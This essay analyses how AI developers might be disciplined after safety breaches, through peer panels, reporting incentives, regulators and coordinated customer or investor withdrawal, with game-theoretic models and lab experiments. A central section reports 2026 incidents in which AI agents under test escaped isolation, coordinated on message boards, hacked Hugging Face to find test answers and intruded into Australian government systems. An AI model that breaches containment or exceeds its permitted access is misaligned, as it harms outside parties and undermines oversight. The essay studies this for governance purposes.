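Despite these objections, everyone had an answer within hours of the decisive event. A panel judging an AI breach would struggle to match that speed because it might have to wait weeks for the developer's records, whereas the swap contracts already defined a default and Greece's actions were public. A finding of default also triggered payment automatically, while nothing obliges an AI developer's customers to leave after a finding of a breach.

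If a finding against an AI developer required twelve votes out of fifteen, four members could block it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have money at stake in AI developers, would need only one ally to protect a developer. Sending blocked cases to outsiders would limit the damage if the outsiders had no financial ties to developers.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes a panel with enforcement powers. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which more than 3,000 US brokerage firms govern themselves under government supervision. Frontier developers would have to join the panel, which could fine them, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, stop a company from operating. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. A developer's rivals would know better than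 most what to look for, but they would also gain if its customers left. Thomas relies on the independent directors and a supervising agency to keep rivals from acting on that interest.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system with voluntary membership. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Revoking a certificate could both penalize a developer and send a public signal. But Ball wants several bodies to compete, so customers might see one body certify a developer that another would reject. The legal protection would also reduce lawsuits, and with them the information that Ramakrishnan expects litigation to produce.

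### Getting developers to report

A regulator or panel can't rule on an event it doesn't know about. Developers often learn of a breach first, and reporting it may lead to fines and lost customers. A developer that cares only about its own losses will report if the loss from reporting is smaller than the chance of discovery times the loss from being discovered. If it would lose 10 by reporting and 30 by being discovered, it will report only if the chance of discovery is above one third.

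A stronger sanction can make this worse. Suppose that customers and investors respond to any confirmed breach with a joint withdrawal that costs the developer another 20, however the breach came to light. The losses become 30 and 50, so the chance of discovery has to exceed 60%. Treating prompt reports more leniently has the opposite effect:

| Treatment of the developer | Loss from reporting | Loss if found out | Chance of discovery needed |
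|---|---|---|---|
| Original losses | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Joint withdrawal after any breach | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Joint withdrawal only if the developer hid the breach | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| No joint withdrawal, and half the loss for a prompt report | 5 | 30 | 17% |

US aviation uses this kind of leniency. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, even if the aviation regulator finds a violation. An AI regulator could waive a fine in the same way, but it couldn't stop customers from leaving once they read the report. To prevent that, the public rule would have to treat promptly reported incidents differently. The leniency would need limits, or a reckless developer could escape any sanction by confessing each time.

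A developer can also avoid learning about breaches. Suppose the chance of discovery is 40%. A developer that knows about a breach will report it, since it loses 10 by reporting and an average of 12 by hiding it. But if it never looks, and can plead ignorance and lose only 15 when someone else finds the breach, its average loss is 6, so it would rather not look.

Ramakrishnan worries about this effect because much of the expertise on frontier AI is inside the companies that build it. Liability gives them a reason not to investigate risks, since their own records could later help a plaintiff. Among other remedies, he suggests extra damages for a developer that failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose a harmful incident. In the example, investigating becomes worthwhile once the loss for an ignorant developer exceeds 25. He would also consider extra damages for developers that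 didn't employ independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. He doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check developers' work before any harm occurs.

The EU's experience suggests that a duty to report is not enough either. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the AI Act requires. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that Brussels learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents have done.

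Placing outside evaluators inside the companies could help with both problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants. An evaluator who can read test logs and attend safety meetings may notice a breach that the developer missed or would prefer to hide. Suppose outsiders would discover 20% of breaches without an evaluator's help. With the original losses of 10 and 30, the developer does better to report every breach it knows about if the chance of discovery is above one third. An evaluator who independently notices and reports slightly more than one breach in six would raise the chance above that level.

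The evaluators would have to be free to report what they find. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading testing organizations, and that some of them probably still own shares in the developers. These organizations also need the developers' permission to test their models, which gives them a reason not to upset the developers. An evaluator does little to deter a developer that can remove her or veto her report. She would need the right to report directly to the regulator or panel, and someone other than the developer would have to decide whether she keeps her job.

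## What customers, investors and regulators did after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. (An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools.) Four months later, OpenAI let outside evaluators begin the first embedded assessments of its models. Customers and investors had no agreed rule for when to withdraw support, so the months after the break-in give some idea of what happens without one.

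### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to do so. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of them found ways to exchange messages and get online, then went looking for the test's answers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. These dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from OpenAI's longer technical report:

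| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the messages and getting online |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service. OpenAI tightens access and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get online again and set up a new message board |
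| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face announced the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to the culprits. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

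Two outside groups, METR (a non-profit that tests frontier models) and Redwood Research (which studies AI safety), also investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt says about 1,200 agents were on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which is probably what a customer would most want to know.

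The agents copied login details and four private code repositories from Hugging Face. They also accessed five customer datasets there, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. OpenAI says its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

### Incidents in Australia and at Anthropic

OpenAI's models had also got into several Australian government websites in June, during training. The most serious case involved the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. smartmania.cz's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that the model had to find how much public money the state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the figures, it gained access to a non-public part of the service, ran commands and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says the model didn't reach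 any patient records.

OpenAI says it learned of the Medicare intrusion only in August, and the Australian government announced it in September. On 28 September OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner. It also promised a task force of Australian experts, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries within the government. By 4 October the number of affected institutions had risen from four to five.

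The public waited about three months to hear about the Medicare intrusion, but only days to hear about the one at Hugging Face, which the company detected itself.

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* claimed that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, which would include Google and Meta. He was defending OpenAI against a lawsuit, so he had a reason to spread the blame. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also concludes that AI labs in general can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test.

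### Customers

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was conciliatory at first, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement included in the company's 21 July announcement (OpenAI, 2026). Within a week he was asking OpenAI for complete records of the agents' actions for researchers to study, and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July.

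The second demand was small compared with OpenAI's cash burn. The company is on course to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays figures The Information obtained from unnamed sources. That is about $123 million a day.

Delangue, Hugging Face's CEO, chose not to sue OpenAI. Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, sees his demands for records and computing power as an attempt to make the breach a problem for the whole field instead of one company's failure. Meeting them would have helped many outsiders as well as Hugging Face. But the demands did not amount to withdrawing support, and Hugging Face kept working with OpenAI, which gave it access to a programme for trusted cyber defenders.

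Revenue figures offer some evidence about other customers, though they rest on unnamed sources. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) relays Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, which began just before the break-in. By the end of November, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, almost the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target. (Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* gave a much higher figure in September, also from unnamed sources. A figure near $70 billion is hard to reconcile with a quarter of $10 billion.)

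These figures rule out a collapse in the summer, but many customers could have left unnoticed. If new and growing customers had added 60% to revenue during the third quarter, OpenAI could have lost a tenth of its existing revenue and still grown by 50%.

The flat revenue in October and November is also hard to interpret. The Wall Street Journal attributes it largely to a lukewarm response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává* adds that Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI, particularly in tools for programming and office work. Customers' safety concerns could have contributed to either trend, since people already unhappy with a product need less additional reason to leave.

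OpenAI also turned away some business itself. In late August it announced that it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, with a proposed end date of 12 November. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, and that about a million people paid for Cursor. If the cut-off went ahead as planned, it would have reduced OpenAI's November revenue for reasons unrelated to any safety breach.

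### Investors

Investors had more leverage than usual that autumn because OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed sources in NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. The final total might reach $20 billion. At the year's average rate, OpenAI would use up $11 billion in about three months.

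The investors who refused could therefore have done real damage, but they probably didn't refuse because of the break-in. NDTV gives three reasons, none of which is safety: a slump in AI shares, alarm at how much AI companies were spending, and possible new obstacles to building data centres after the US midterm elections.

Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares at the same time, offers a rough comparison. The valuation that buyers discussed for it fell from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, a drop of 13% to 20%, while OpenAI's asking price fell by 11%. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives different starting points, from which OpenAI's valuation fell by 17% and Anthropic's by 25%. On either set of figures, investors didn't mark OpenAI down more than its main rival. They may have ignored the break-in, or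 they may have grown more worried about both companies, since Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own.

OpenAI's new valuation was 47% higher than its March valuation of $852 billion. Anyone who had lost faith in the company could have refused to pay more than the March price, though the valuation might have risen further without the break-in. SoftBank, Sequoia and T. Rowe Price were among the investors.

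Buyers of Anthropic's shares had even less excuse for being unaware of the dangers, since the company had described them at length in its prospectus. Its November listing was still the largest in history, raising $81 billion according to NTV and more than $100 billion according to CzechCrunch. The warnings may have deterred some investors, but plenty of others bought shares.

Disappointing revenue had a clearer effect. When the Wall Street Journal reported in early December that OpenAI was missing its targets, shares in several companies that depend on it fell within a day. SoftBank lost 7%, and Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, lost more than 5%. Because OpenAI isn't listed, a study of the break-in modelled on Karpoff and colleagues' work on accounting fraud would have to use the share prices of such companies on 21 July instead.

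### Regulators

Public authorities did more than customers or investors, but mostly they asked questions. In August, the European Commission made its first formal requests for information. That month, a coalition of 15 US states demanded transparency from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September, Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry into the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

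The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating several AI developers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed this on 30 September. But Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted it.

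California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and SGGP reports that it had made only 27 of these cases public. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to supply details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

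California wants $2,500 for each violation, along with monitoring and secure testing, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000, or about two minutes of OpenAI's revenue at $50 billion a year. A different way of counting could make the penalty far larger. The state's other demands may matter more to OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta also wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

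In November the Australian government accepted every recommendation of a review it had ordered after the Medicare intrusion, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027 under which AI developers would have to report cyber incidents and misbehaving models immediately, and a new regulator could test models and impose sanctions. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting of break-ins by their agents. Until the law passes, each developer decides whether to disclose such break-ins.

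The White House preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026), but it has no legal force.

None of these steps took a contract or permission away from OpenAI, though California's lawsuit may eventually lead to restrictions and an Australian regulator may impose some. The US government relied on questions and promises after the break-in, whereas earlier in the year it had used its strongest measure, a ban on Pentagon contracts, against Anthropic in a dispute over terms of use.

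### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI itself chose the most visible interruptions to its work. After the break-in, it locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed the training of its newest models. In late September, after its agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites, it also paused training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI said it would resume once it had stricter safeguards.

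OpenAI also held back products. In September it classed its Astra model as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this rating required stronger safeguards. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of a version called GPT-6.1 Astra.

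OpenAI chose when to begin and end these pauses, so they weren't withdrawal by outsiders. They may still have discouraged customers from leaving, since a bank that sees its supplier stop training after an accident has less reason to think that leaving would improve matters. OpenAI may also have paused because it feared that regulators or customers would otherwise act, in which case the threat of withdrawal worked without anyone leaving. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these happened.

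The embedded assessments mentioned above were another of OpenAI's own measures. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the day California sued, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling confidential information. According to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, one of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company had cited how he communicated with METR about the break-in to justify his dismissal. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety or to speaking openly. If Korbak is right, though, other employees may be more careful about what they tell the new assessors.

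### What each position would have predicted

There was no visible joint withdrawal. Supporters of a public rule could say they expected this, because there was no agreed test and each customer had to guess what the others thought. But Hadfield and Weingast's model would probably have predicted the same result with a rule, because its buyers boycott only if they expect large enough losses from future breaches. OpenAI's customers lost nothing in July, so unless they expected to suffer much worse later, a rule would have given them no selfish reason to leave.

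The events fit Weingast's earlier work on divide and conquer quite well. Unlike the ruler in that work, OpenAI didn't choose its victim, but the effect on everyone else was similar. Hugging Face had a grievance that most other companies didn't share. Its public demands drew plenty of attention, but apparently few others followed its example. In Cason and Mui's experiments, victims' protests likewise seldom persuaded the other responder to join them.

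The prediction is less clear if each group judges for itself. Research on polluters suggests that companies' reputations suffer little when they harm outsiders, which is consistent with how investors behaved here. Someone who believes in cascades might still have expected the most easily offended customers to leave and others to follow. App data for late July, like the data that recorded the boycott of ChatGPT earlier in the year, would help show whether the break-in had this effect.

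Customers may have been waiting for an official finding, which had not come by early December. The Commission was still gathering information, and California had only made an accusation. If a court later rules against OpenAI and customers then leave in large numbers, that would support this explanation. If hardly any leave, it will be hard to argue that they were only waiting for an official finding.

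### Why customers may have stayed

Observers lacked a shared standard for judging how serious the breach was. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, compares the episode to a Rorschach test, because some people took it as an argument for open models and others as a reason to slow AI development down. Delangue called it the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, while one security researcher thought that some of the affected services had been left open to intruders. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for corporate security teams, says that OpenAI's report did not settle which standards and controls the industry should adopt. A security chief who wanted to drop OpenAI would have had to persuade her board that this was a serious breach without a recognized definition to cite.

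But this matters only if she wanted to drop OpenAI. A better explanation, it seems to me, is that most customers weren't harmed, so they would have stayed even if everybody had agreed that a breach had occurred. They might have worried about being next, particularly since GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI answered that worry by saying the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack. The METR and Redwood investigation couldn't confirm or refute this, because its terms excluded the safeguards.

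Switching costs deter some companies from leaving, but they can't fully explain why customers stayed. Anthropic's success in programming and office tools suggests that business customers will change supplier, or at least send new work elsewhere, when they prefer another product. If switching costs were the main reason people stayed, consumers should have left in much greater numbers than companies with software built around OpenAI's models.

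Growing demand could have hidden the loss of customers during the third quarter. It could also have made that loss less of a threat to OpenAI, if the company could resell the computing capacity those customers had used. This explanation works less well for October and November, when revenue stopped growing. We can't tell from flat revenue whether existing customers were leaving faster or new ones were arriving more slowly.

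Customers also had no clearly safer developer to move to, and switching costs deter customers much more when the alternatives look equally dangerous. For example, if a company thinks there is a 2% chance each year that an incident at OpenAI will cost it $10 million, its expected loss is $200,000 a year. If it thinks the chance is only 0.5% at a rival, moving there saves $150,000 a year, which would repay a switching cost of $300,000 in two years. If it thinks the rival is just as risky, moving saves nothing, and even a tiny switching cost is a reason to stay.

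After Anthropic's disclosure in July, it was hard to say that its models were safer than OpenAI's. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face*, written for corporate security chiefs, covered both companies' incidents together. Incident counts don't show which company is safer, because OpenAI's 80 or more cases include ones it never published, and developers may differ in what they count as losing control. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that barely looks. Leaving the company with the most known incidents would give developers another reason not to search for them.

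The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and examine full records. Narrower investigations would come first, to establish the basic facts quickly. If researchers investigated several developers by the same method, customers would have a better basis for choosing between them.

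Some customers could use an open model on their own computers instead. During the attack, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. Commercial models' safeguards had blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face now advises companies to have a capable model ready that they can run themselves. A company that follows this advice for security reasons will also find it easier to leave a developer later. But running a model in-house doesn't make the model safer, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable hacking abilities soon.

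These explanations could all be true, and we can't tell from a single episode how much each one mattered. Nobody knows what would have happened if there had been a published rule, or if the agents had stolen the data of OpenAI's own customers. Other events between July and December also complicate the picture. OpenAI released new models, stopped training twice, and fell out with the owner of Cursor, while Anthropic listed its shares and technology stocks slumped. Comparing customers would help more than further study of OpenAI's total revenue. Companies that already used several developers' models could have left easily. If they moved no more work away from OpenAI after 21 July than companies that relied on it entirely, the difficulty of switching probably wasn't what kept customers there. If the Hugging Face users whose datasets the agents accessed were much more likely to leave than other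 users, that would suggest that most customers stayed because the break-in hadn't hurt them.

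## How much uncertainty joint withdrawal can survive

On 21 July 2026, any OpenAI customer could read that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A customer thinking of leaving still had to guess whether the break-in counted as a safety breach, whether other customers knew that it did, and how many of them would have to leave before OpenAI gave in. Some of these doubts do much more damage to joint withdrawal than others.

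### Whether the developer crossed the line

Suppose a sanction needs all ten of a developer's largest customers, and each has a tipping belief of 0.4. The public rule is slightly vague, so each customer has a 90% chance of classing a particular incident as a breach. A customer that is sure the incident was a breach needs the other nine to agree. If they judge independently, the chance of that is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, which is just below the tipping belief, so the customer stays. If each had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all nine agreed would be 63%, and leaving would be worthwhile. With a tipping belief of 0.8, each would need about a 98% chance of agreeing for leaving to be worthwhile.

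Real customers don't judge independently, because those who read the same security bulletin tend to make the same mistakes. A shared mistake harms coordination less than a disagreement does. If all ten customers wrongly conclude that an incident was a breach, they still leave together, but they punish a developer that did nothing wrong. A developer that expects to be punished whether or not it commits a breach has less reason to behave well.

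### Whether the others know

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who need to act together on news that only one of them receives. The example also works with two customers of an AI developer. Company A finds out that the developer has committed a breach, and its computer emails company B. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. On average, 99 emails arrive before that happens.

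Leaving costs each company 3, and each gets a benefit of 5 if both leave. A company therefore expects to gain from leaving only if it believes the other will leave with a probability above 0.6, which is the tipping belief. Neither company has a reason to leave without a breach, and breaches are rare.

If B receives nothing, there was probably no breach, so B stays. Suppose A has sent one email and heard nothing back. Either the email got lost (a 1% chance), or it arrived and B's reply got lost (a 0.99% chance). A therefore puts the probability that B knows about the breach at 49.7%. That is below 0.6, so A stays too, even though it knows about the breach.

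Next, suppose B has received A's first email and replied, but heard nothing more. Either its reply got lost or A's next email did. If the reply got lost, A is in the position just described and will stay. B can therefore be at most 49.7% confident that A will leave, so B stays. The same reasoning applies however many emails get through. Neither company ever leaves, although each would gain 2 if they left together, and they could do so if the breach were common knowledge.

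This result holds only if both companies are fairly reluctant to leave. If leaving cost either of them only 2, its tipping belief would be 0.4, so 49.7% confidence would be enough. Joint withdrawal would then be possible after one or two emails.

Having a regulator email both companies at the same time also solves the problem. If 1% of emails again get lost, a company that receives the notice is 99% sure that the other has received it too, and neither needs a confirmation. With a tipping belief of 0.6, they could coordinate even if almost 40% of the emails were lost. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) gets this kind of result with a mediator who informs both players symmetrically.

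*Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion can also hold for groups of more than two whose members meet publicly but never all together. An AI developer's customers might discuss a breach at a trade conference, its investors on an earnings call and its regulators at a summit. Each meeting creates common knowledge only among the people who attend, whereas a published determination can reach all three groups at once.

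### How many must leave

Everyone may know about the breach while nobody knows how much loss of support the developer can withstand. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) analyses situations like this, in which each party has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of a fact that affects everyone. Its examples include bank runs and currency attacks.

Suppose a developer has many small supporters and gives in if at least a share *s* of them withdraws. Withdrawing lowers a supporter's payoff by *k*, and success adds 1 to the payoff of each supporter that withdrew. Those that stay get 0 whatever happens. Free riding doesn't arise because only supporters that withdraw can benefit.

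If *s* is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, there are two stable outcomes. Everyone can withdraw and gain 1 − *k*, or everyone can stay. If each party instead has only a private estimate of *s*, even a very small error in the estimates leaves only one outcome. Withdrawal succeeds if *s* is below 1 − *k* and fails if it is above.

To see why, suppose that each party withdraws if its estimate of *s* is below some cutoff, and consider a party whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. It can't tell whether its estimate is high or low compared with the others', so from its point of view the share with lower estimates, who will withdraw, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that this share reaches *s* is therefore 1 − *s*. The party is indifferent between leaving and staying when 1 − *s* equals *k*, so the cutoff must be 1 − *k*.

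At *k* = 0.4 the cutoff is 0.6. A developer with strength *s* = 0.8 therefore survives, although a full withdrawal would defeat it and leave every participant better off by 0.6. Parties hold back because some developers, those with *s* above 1, are too strong to defeat. A party that estimates *s* at 0.99 worries that many others have estimates above 1 and will stay, so it stays too. A party with an estimate of 0.97 then worries that those at 0.99 will stay, and the same reasoning deters parties with lower estimates, down to 0.6.

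Reducing *k* to 0.2 would raise the cutoff to 0.8, so cheaper switching makes stronger developers vulnerable. Developers can also protect themselves by holding extra cash, even if they never spend it. Morris and Shin show that extra foreign reserves can prevent an attack on a currency purely by discouraging speculators. Similarly, if a developer borrows enough cash to raise its *s* from 0.55 to 0.65, its supporters will stay instead of leaving, even though they could defeat it at either level.

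### When everyone gets the same figure

Now suppose a regulator publishes an accurate stress test showing that *s* is 0.8. Everyone knows the figure and knows that the others know it, so it is again possible for the parties either to all withdraw or to all stay. They can withdraw together if each thinks success is at least 40% likely. But if each expects the others to stay, withdrawing alone is still pointless.

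Publication could even help a weak developer. At *s* = 0.5, precise private estimates would have led everyone to withdraw, but if the figure is public, everyone staying is also a stable outcome. Whether publication helps coordinate withdrawal depends on what people expect each other to do, and a public rule for when to withdraw could set that expectation.

The figure doesn't have to be perfect to have this effect. Morris and Shin calculate when it happens in a simple example, where an investment pays more as more people join. People's choices depend on each other when the investment's quality is between 0 and 1 on their scale. If the typical error in public information is 0.2, there is a single outcome as long as the typical private error is below about 0.13. If the public error falls to 0.1, the private error has to be below about 0.034. So when the public error halves, the private error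 must fall to just over a quarter of its previous limit to prevent a second outcome.

Public information also affects people's choices more than its content alone would justify. Morris and Shin observe that a briefing moves markets more when given on a conference call with hundreds of investors than when given privately, because listeners on the call learn what others have heard. They also cite Michael Chwe's research on Super Bowl advertising, which is unusually expensive per viewer. Its buyers tend to sell products that people want partly because others have them, such as the Apple Macintosh, rather than products like batteries.

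### An experiment with public and private information

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels compared public and private information in the laboratory in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). They ran 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 15. These details come from their earlier working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001).

Each student chose repeatedly between a safe payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky option. The risky option paid *Y* points, a random number from 10 to 90, but only if enough others chose it too. The higher *Y* was, the fewer players were needed. In most sessions, the risky option needed ten of the 15 players when *Y* was 40 and five when it was 60. In 13 sessions, everyone knew the true *Y*. In the other 12, each student got a private hint about *Y* that could be up to 10 points too high or too low.

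The table shows how high *Y* had to be, on average, before the risky option succeeded in those sessions. A lower number means that the students were bolder:

| Safe payment | Best possible for the group | Global-game prediction for private hints | Result with private hints | Result with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 44 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 66 | 55 | 53 |

Public information made the students slightly bolder, lowering the level of *Y* needed by about 2.5 points across all sessions. This raised the chance of success by only about three percentage points. Public information also made the groups more consistent. A clear dividing line separated successes from failures in 24 of 26 sets of rounds with public information, compared with nine of 24 with private hints. The theory allows two outcomes when information is public, but Heinemann and colleagues found no sign that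 this made behaviour less predictable.

The students often seemed to settle on a value of *Y* at which the number of players needed dropped by one. These values stood out, so they worked as focal points. But no group settled on an outcome that needed more than 12 of its 15 members, so withdrawals that need nearly everyone may fail even with excellent information.

This experiment mainly tests the effect of uncertainty about how many people must act, though the private hints also left students unsure what the others had heard. Heinemann and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people reasoned through no more than about three levels of beliefs about other people's beliefs. That suggests two companies that had exchanged fifty confirmations would probably leave in practice, despite Rubinstein's argument.

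The results probably apply better to investors than to customers. In the experiment, only those who took the risk could win the larger prize. Similarly, a shareholder who fears a collapse in the price has to sell to avoid the loss, but a customer who stays can still benefit if other customers' leaving makes the product safer. The students also had 16 rounds of practice with prompt feedback, while customers may face only one serious breach in years.

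Clear information doesn't always make withdrawal more likely. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that clear information would help lenders who could save a company by continuing to fund it. If an AI developer's lenders would all do better by keeping it alive, publishing its finances might help them coordinate to keep funding it.

### When everyone benefits, whoever pays

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that uncertainty did much more damage when the benefits went to everyone. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each to contribute to the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Each chip contributed also earned every member €0.05. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and made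 non-binding pledges.

When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. Most students contributed 15 chips, the obvious equal share. If all the others did this, the group still needed the remaining student's 15 chips, and that student would save at most €6 by contributing nothing but lose €15. In each of the two groups that failed, one member gave much less than promised.

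All ten groups still reached the threshold when the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, average contributions fell to 77 chips, about half of what students had pledged. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, ten of which also faced an uncertain loss, 16 were certain to suffer the loss and the other four had at least an 80% chance of suffering it.

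Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty the groups should be able to survive. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of *R* chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Buying it is therefore worthwhile only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, which means that *R* must be no more than 15.8. They tested this on 500 students:

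| Possible threshold | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140–160 condition, no group avoided it. (The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so they may come from the same groups.)

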